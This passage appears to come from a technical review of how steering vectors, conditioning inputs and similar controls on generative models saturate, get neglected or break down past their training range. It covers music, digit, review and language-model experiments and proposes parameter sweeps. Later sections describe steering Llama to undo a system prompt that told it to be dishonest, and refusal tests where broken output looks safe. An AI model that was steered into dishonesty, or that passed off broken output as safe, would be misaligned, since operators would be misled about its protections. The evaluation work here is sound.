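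These are guesses, but they fit two of the return-conditioned agents. The walker2d agent levelled off above its best recorded return, which looks like the edge case, and the ant agent ignored its target return, which looks like the default. The two cases may also differ in entropy, since edge behaviour would keep the entropy that was normal for the highest training values.

A request that conflicts with a generator's strong tendency should be a good test of whether it reverts to familiar patterns. *PFlow-T* (Khilar, 2026) reports such a test with images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 8, which have one, zero and two holes, respectively. PFlow-T trains a network to reopen holes that a program has filled in, so the filled regions in its starting image show where the holes belong. The comparison model is an ordinary diffusion model that receives a 64-number description of the requested shape.

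In the conflict test, the requested number of holes was supposed to be unusual for the digit. When the request included at least one hole, PFlow-T matched it in 92.0% of cases and the diffusion model in 9.7%. Khilar reasons that a model that had learned only the usual shapes would return to them in this test.

But the diffusion model also fails without any conflict:

| Holes requested, no conflict | PFlow-T | Diffusion model |
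|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| One | 96.0% | 3.2% |
| Two | 84.8% | 0.0% |

The diffusion model almost never drew a hole. If it had drawn the three digits about equally often regardless of the request, it would have matched each request about a third of the time. Khilar describes its images as thin strokes that don't close, which is closer to breakdown than to a return to common digits. PFlow-T's success is also weak evidence that a model can avoid returning to familiar patterns, since its input already marks the holes and neither network appears to receive a digit label that could conflict with them. It scored 84.7% for two holes with the conflict, nearly the same as without it.

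Music generators show more clearly what models produce by default. *MADLIBS* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with five ways of writing prompts, from a blank line to random sentences with realistic grammar, and generated 10,000 clips per method from each model. It measured features such as key, tempo and instruments, and compared them with those of music made by people.

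The choice of model affected the output more than the method of writing prompts did. On average, changing the method shifted a typical feature about half as much as changing the model did, or about a third as much when the researchers left out the blank prompt. One method had only 64 different prompts, each an ordinary description naming a mood, a style and an instrument, while another had 10,000. Within each model, both led to a similar spread of keys and instruments, so strange wording probably isn't the main reason for the narrow output.

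The models made common choices more common. They favoured keys such as C and G major, and piano, drums and bass guitar took up a larger share than in the human recordings. One model, ACE-Step, almost never used certain keys. Keating and colleagues also measured variety as the average distance between clips in a numerical representation of their sound. It was 0.61 for human music, 0.52 for DiffRhythm, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.33 for ACE-Step. ACE-Step had the least variety even though it followed its prompts most closely. The models' tempos, however, covered at least as wide a range as those of the human recordings.

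These results show which outputs are common when a prompt leaves most choices open. They don't show that a model would ignore a direct request for a rare key, because the study sampled prompts broadly rather than requesting particular extremes. The models' training data aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether C major was just as dominant there. The distances also don't measure output entropy, since the choice of each note could be uncertain even if most outputs end up in G major.

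## How can these failures be detected and limited, and what do they mean for reliability?

Developers can detect most of these failures by sweeping the control well past its training range and measuring other properties as well as the one it sets.

### A sweep past the range

The developer starts the sweep by finding the training range. For a trained input such as a word count, the developer lists the values in the data and checks which settings of the other controls appear with each value. A steering vector has no such list, so the developer can instead run ordinary prompts through the model and record how far their activations lie from the average. These distances give a scale for judging how far a given steering strength moves the activations.

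Some test prompts should have no requirement besides the control, and others should add one that a program can check, such as a tense or a list of exactly ten items. With 50 prompts, 12 control settings and 20 samples per combination, the test produces 12,000 outputs. One setting should be no control, to distinguish neglect from saturation. The others should cover the training range, cluster around its edge, and then double until the text fails or the scores stop changing.

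At each control setting, the developer records the property achieved, compliance with the other instructions, text quality, output entropy and variety across samples. What counts as compliance depends on the task. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) steers models towards secure code, where the developer also has to check that the code parses and works. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues test pairs of concepts such as humour and persuasiveness in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, and point out that systematic tests of several controls at once are still limited. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) argues for judging steering by whether it stays usable in deployment and avoids worst-case failures, instead of by success on clean prompts. Results for the worst prompts should therefore be reported separately, alongside the average.

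| Outcome | Property | Other instructions | Quality | Entropy and variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued following | keeps changing as requested | met | normal | roughly unchanged |
| Saturation | stays at the level it reached near the edge | met | normal | roughly unchanged |
| Control neglect | returns to its uncontrolled level | met | normal | close to uncontrolled levels |
| Breakdown, prompt lost | often close to the request | missed | fluent but off the task | different prompts give similar texts |
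| Breakdown, repetition | score unreliable | missed | poor | entropy falls as the text goes on |
| Breakdown, incoherence | score unreliable | missed | poor | many different words, entropy high or low |

### A control that passed its own check

A control can appear successful inside the model when the output has already broken down. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) reports this in a restaurant review generator. The generator receives a concept code, a list of numbers with a separate part for each of four attributes (sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense). During training, an encoder computes the code from a real review, and small classifiers learn to predict the attributes from the code. At deployment there is no review to encode, so the developer must construct a code from the requested attributes.

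Bing and Shao compared three ways to do this. Classifier inversion adjusts the code over 50 steps until the small classifiers detect the requested attributes. Reference encoding uses the code of an existing review that has those attributes. The label prior is a small network that predicts the average training code for each combination of attributes. The table shows the average accuracy over the four attributes, for combinations that occurred in training. Random guessing would score 42.5%.

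| Source of the code | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Inversion, with a pull towards all training codes | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Inversion, with a pull towards codes that share the label | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| Label prior | 67.7% | 81.7% |

Inversion reached its goal, in that the small classifiers detected the right attributes in the code. But they had no way to penalise a code for being unlike any in training. Inverted codes were 3.3 to 3.7 units from the centre of the training codes, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for codes from the label prior, using a distance measure that accounts for the normal spread of the codes. In the Llama model, the inverted code changed the last layer's activations by 85 times their own size.

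A language model judged 20 of the texts that GPT-2 wrote from inverted codes and classed none as a fluent review. Nine were repetitive or incoherent. The other eleven were grammatical but read like city news or television summaries, which means GPT-2 had reverted to the kind of text it was pretrained on.

For a combination of attributes left out of training, the label prior also beat reference encoding, by 55.2% to 47.6% with GPT-2 and 76.1% to 63.8% with Llama. A single review has its own quirks, which averaging removes. In the one model where Bing and Shao measured this variation, codes differed more within a combination than between combinations. On a medium-sized GPT-2, however, the label prior scored 61.5%, below the 68.7% of the strongest published system.

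### Scores that pass broken text as healthy

Low perplexity can make a repetitive loop look like good writing. Suppose a model writes a sentence that a second model predicts at 6 bits per word, then repeats it nine times at 0.1 bits per word. The average over all ten copies is 0.69 bits per word, which is a perplexity of 1.6. Ordinary text at 4 bits per word has a perplexity of 16, so the loop scores about ten times better.

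Low output entropy doesn't prove that a steered model has fallen into repetition, because entropy is also low when a model copies a quotation correctly or gives the only right answer. A developer needs to count repeated phrases directly and record entropy for each word instead of as one average.

Variety scores can fail in the opposite direction, because broken text can score high. Bing and Shao measured the share of distinct word pairs in the GPT-2 texts and found it was highest, at 0.50, for the broken texts from plain inversion. Adding a pull towards the training codes made the text far more predictable, lowering perplexity from 132 to around 20, but the variety score also fell, to about 0.30. Jumbled text therefore scores well on variety and badly on perplexity, while repetitive loops do the reverse, so using both measures makes either failure much harder to miss.

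The classifier that scores the controlled property can also mislead if it tends to give broken text one particular label. In one test on product reviews, the only unseen combination was positive reviews of clothing. Inversion appeared to get the sentiment right 99.4% of the time, but it got the topic right only 9.7% of the time, and the classifier tended to rate broken text as positive.

Bing and Shao give the same explanation for a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in which one sentiment classifier scored inversion at 50.0% and another at 91.6%. The explanation fits less well there, because a classifier that always answered "positive" would score about 50%, and the second classifier was also right on 83% of the negative requests. Some sentiment evidently survived in the broken text, and the first classifier's score of exactly 50.0% may itself result from defaulting to one answer.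 Scoring deliberately scrambled text before the sweep would reveal such defaults.

### Limiting how far activations move

The pull towards training codes shows that staying close to familiar states helps. Vogels, Wong and colleagues apply a similar idea to steering vectors in *In-Distribution Steering* (2025). They collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour and reduce them to a smaller number of dimensions. They then measure how far each activation lies from the centre of the group, relative to the group's spread in each direction. The limit is the distance that 95% of the group's own activations fall within. For each token and layer, the steering strength is

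the largest α for which the distance of h + αv from the group stays within the limit

This is a quadratic equation in α, so the program can solve it directly at each step. For example, if the group has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in a single dimension, the limit is about 14. If adding v raises the activation by 6, a token at 4 gets a strength of (14 − 4)/6 = 1.67 and a token at 9 gets 0.83. If no strength brings the token within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest. The method steers only at layers where the vector separates the two kinds of prompt well.

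Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models and three tasks with free-form answers. The score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and it is negative if steering spoils more answers than it corrects. MERA, a rival method, sets the steering strength from a classifier's estimate of how much correction a token needs. The figures below are averages over the six models.

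| Method | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

A fixed strength of 1 had the lowest perplexity but corrected far fewer answers than In-Distribution Steering, so low perplexity may only mean that the control had little effect. The comparison somewhat disadvantages MERA, which is mainly meant for tasks with a single short answer, where the two adaptive methods ranked much closer together.

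Steering strength was a poor predictor of breakdown. On a task about refusing requests, MERA's average strength in a small Gemma model was 0.28 and the text became incoherent, while In-Distribution Steering averaged 0.12 and worked. On another task, In-Distribution Steering averaged 0.33 in the same model without breaking down. Breakdown seems to depend more on how far the activation ends up from normal ones than on the strength.

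Vogels and colleagues measure the normal range of activations at the last token of a prompt but apply the limit to every token the model generates. Activations in the middle of an answer may have a different normal range, so the limit may not suit them. The researchers also measure quality only by perplexity, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would still score well.

### Steering fewer tokens and fewer steps

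Steering only the tokens that need it can also limit the damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* trains a classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations and uses its boundary to decide which tokens to change. One method moves every token below the boundary to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects each of these tokens across the boundary, so at a strength of 1, a token 3 units below it ends up 3 units above. Neither method changes tokens that are already on the honest side, whereas uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.

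Researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo the effect by steering. A second language model scored the replies from 0 to 100.

| | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Uniform steering | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
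| Steering to a target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Steering by reflection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Despite the study's title, targeted steering didn't improve coherence in the honesty test, but it had advantages elsewhere. Uniform steering lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability, while reflection largely preserved them. Over several turns of conversation, the model also repeated earlier text most under uniform steering. In the honesty conversations, the judge still rated the repetitive replies as coherent. Coherence scores can therefore miss repetition, which needs to be counted separately.

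With uniform steering towards compassion, replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so many replies were probably cut off. Reply length is easy to record in a sweep and would have revealed this.

Steering to a target lowered Llama's general ability in the honesty test because tokens from ordinary, harmless prompts fell near or below the boundary, and the method changed them too.

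A program can also steer more at some steps than at others. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found in *Steering Without Breaking* that different properties of a diffusion language model's text form at different refinement steps. In one model, the topic was half formed after 2% of the steps and the sentiment after 23%. They therefore concentrate steering on the steps where the target property is forming.

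Zhou and colleagues' simplified analysis explains why this should help. It assumes that the damage at each step grows with the square of the steering strength. Suppose a property can change at only one of four steps, and steering at a given strength does the same damage at each. Steering all four steps at strength 1 causes 4 units of damage, while steering only the right step at strength 1 produces the same change with 1 unit. The assumption holds only for small strengths, so the analysis can't predict what happens at extreme ones. Still, Zhou and colleagues report that their method balances control and quality better than constant steering across seven tasks on four models.

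### Adjusting the strength by feedback

A controller can also correct the steering strength during generation, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, built one for a model that generates music note by note. They steer through a sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the 128 strongest of 4,096 features at each step and sets the others to zero. If the user raises the strength gradually, nothing happens until the steered features are among the 128 strongest, and then the music changes abruptly.

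The controller measures how active the target features are, subtracts this from the desired level to get the error, and sets

strength = error + 0.05 · accumulated error + 0.01 · latest change in error

With the pitch settings and a constant error of 0.7, the strength starts at about 0.7 and rises to 1.2 as the accumulated error reaches its cap of 10. The accumulated part raises a weak push above the threshold. Without it, the average strength stayed at 0.66, which was too low.

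For higher pitch, the controller raised the average about as much as a fixed strength of 3 did, while using an average strength of 1.15, 62% less. The average pitch rose from 68.8 semitones to 72.7 with the controller and 72.3 with the fixed strength. The distance from real music was 5.3% lower with the controller than with the fixed strength, but both distances were well above that of the unsteered music.

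For longer notes, the controller did worse. It raised the average duration from 8.0 to 18.9 units, compared with 22.2 for the fixed strength, and its measured loss of quality was about three times as large. Prokopiou and colleagues suggest that the constant changes in strength harmed the music in this case. The evidence comes from one model and 40 pieces per setting, without listening tests.

The controller also monitors the model's internal features, not the notes themselves. Bing and Shao's inverted codes passed an internal check but still produced broken text, so this kind of controller needs a separate check on the output.

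### Reaching new values by small edits

The methods described so far avoid unfamiliar states. In *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023) instead try to produce outputs beyond the training range. They assume that a small improvement looks much the same anywhere on the scale. For example, adding "very" makes a review slightly more positive whether it began at three stars or four.

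They create training examples by hiding some words in a review and letting a language model fill the gaps. A scorer then estimates both versions' ratings, and they keep the pair if the ratings differ by less than 0.4 stars. Each pair gives an editing model one example of raising the rating and one of lowering it. At deployment, the editor revises a text ten times in the requested direction. It receives only "increase" or "decrease", like the game-level generators that received a direction instead of a number.

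The reviews used for training had two to four stars, and the hardest targets were below 1.5 and above 4.5. The method did best when the editor wrote five candidates at each step and the scorer picked one. Outside the training range, this version clearly outperformed the alternatives, including a generator that received the target rating as an input. In another task, the training proteins had stability scores from −4 to 10, where lower is more stable. One example in the paper reaches −5.57 after ten edits.

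The scorer is the main weakness, because it was trained only on examples within the training range and may be wrong beyond it. Padmakumar and colleagues couldn't rely on its scores to decide when to stop, so they used a fixed number of edits. Later edits also start from texts that are less and less like the training examples. They evaluated the final reviews with a second model trained on all five star levels. A developer without extreme examples couldn't train such a model.

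### What a cap costs

A cap prevents many breakdowns but rules out true extrapolation. A cap at 20 words would have prevented the LSTM's success with longer sentences in the experiment by Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick. The conservative penalty for return-conditioned agents avoids this drawback.

Even a distance limit set near the right value can make steering slightly less effective. Vogels and colleagues found that steering improved a little when they loosened the limit slightly. Bing and Shao varied the pull towards the training codes over a wider range, and GPT-2's accuracy rose from 43.8% without it to 57.4% at a weight of 0.1, then fell to 48.7% at a weight of 3. Too strong a pull brings all the codes close to the same average, which makes the attributes hard to tell apart.

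A cap can also mislead users who don't know about it. If a program caps a 0-to-10 dial at 6, settings 6 to 10 all produce the same output. A user who asks for 10 and gets a mild result may blame the prompt or the model, or may not notice. This is an inference about products based on how caps work, not a published finding. The program could avoid the problem by returning the value it applied, and GenCtrl's method could estimate which values users can reach.

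*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) similarly always reports the probabilities that the model reached under steering. It does so because it sets the steering strength for a choice between two options with a linear approximation, which is accurate near zero but can miss its target.

### Consequences for tests and safety settings

Good results in the middle of a control's range don't show that it is reliable at the ends. In tests by Vogels and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 on the refusal task at a fixed strength of 1, but only 0.05 at 1.5. Perplexity rose only from 5.8 to 7.6, so a developer who monitored only perplexity might have missed the drop in score.

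Steering at high strength can also appear to have no effect because the model's output has broken down. On the same task with the small Gemma model, MERA scored 0.01 while In-Distribution Steering scored 0.92 with the same kind of vector, so MERA's low score is weak evidence that the vector has no influence on refusal. In the published example, the steered model was supposed to answer a question about getting prescription drugs under false pretences, but under MERA it produced a string of broken, repeated words. Counting only harmful answers would have made this model look safe, which is the error Cao and colleagues warn against.

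Bing and Shao's trained models followed the concept code when it came from the label prior, but accuracy was at chance under inversion. The inversion result alone might have led them to a similar error, concluding that the code carried no control. Before concluding that a trait is absent, an evaluator should therefore show that the outputs were readable and that weaker settings also had no effect.

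What these failures mean for safety settings is mostly inference, because the closest published evidence comes from experiments rather than deployed safety controls. The honesty steering described above raised the score from 24 to between 62 and 77, well short of the 93 that the model reached with a good prompt. It is unclear whether the effect had saturated, because the best setting for both targeted methods was the highest one tested, and honesty might have kept rising at higher strengths.

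The effect of a given steering strength can depend on which text is steered. Uniform steering at a strength of 4 raised the honesty score to 75 when applied to both the prompt and the reply, but only to 38 when applied to the reply alone.

If a safety setting saturates, operators may overestimate the protection that a high value provides. Suppose that raising the setting from 0 to 5 cuts harmful replies from 8% to 2%, but raising it further changes nothing. An operator who chooses 10 for a riskier group of users gets no more protection than at 5. If the developer published the measured rates of harmful and usable replies at each setting, the operator could see this before relying on the higher value.
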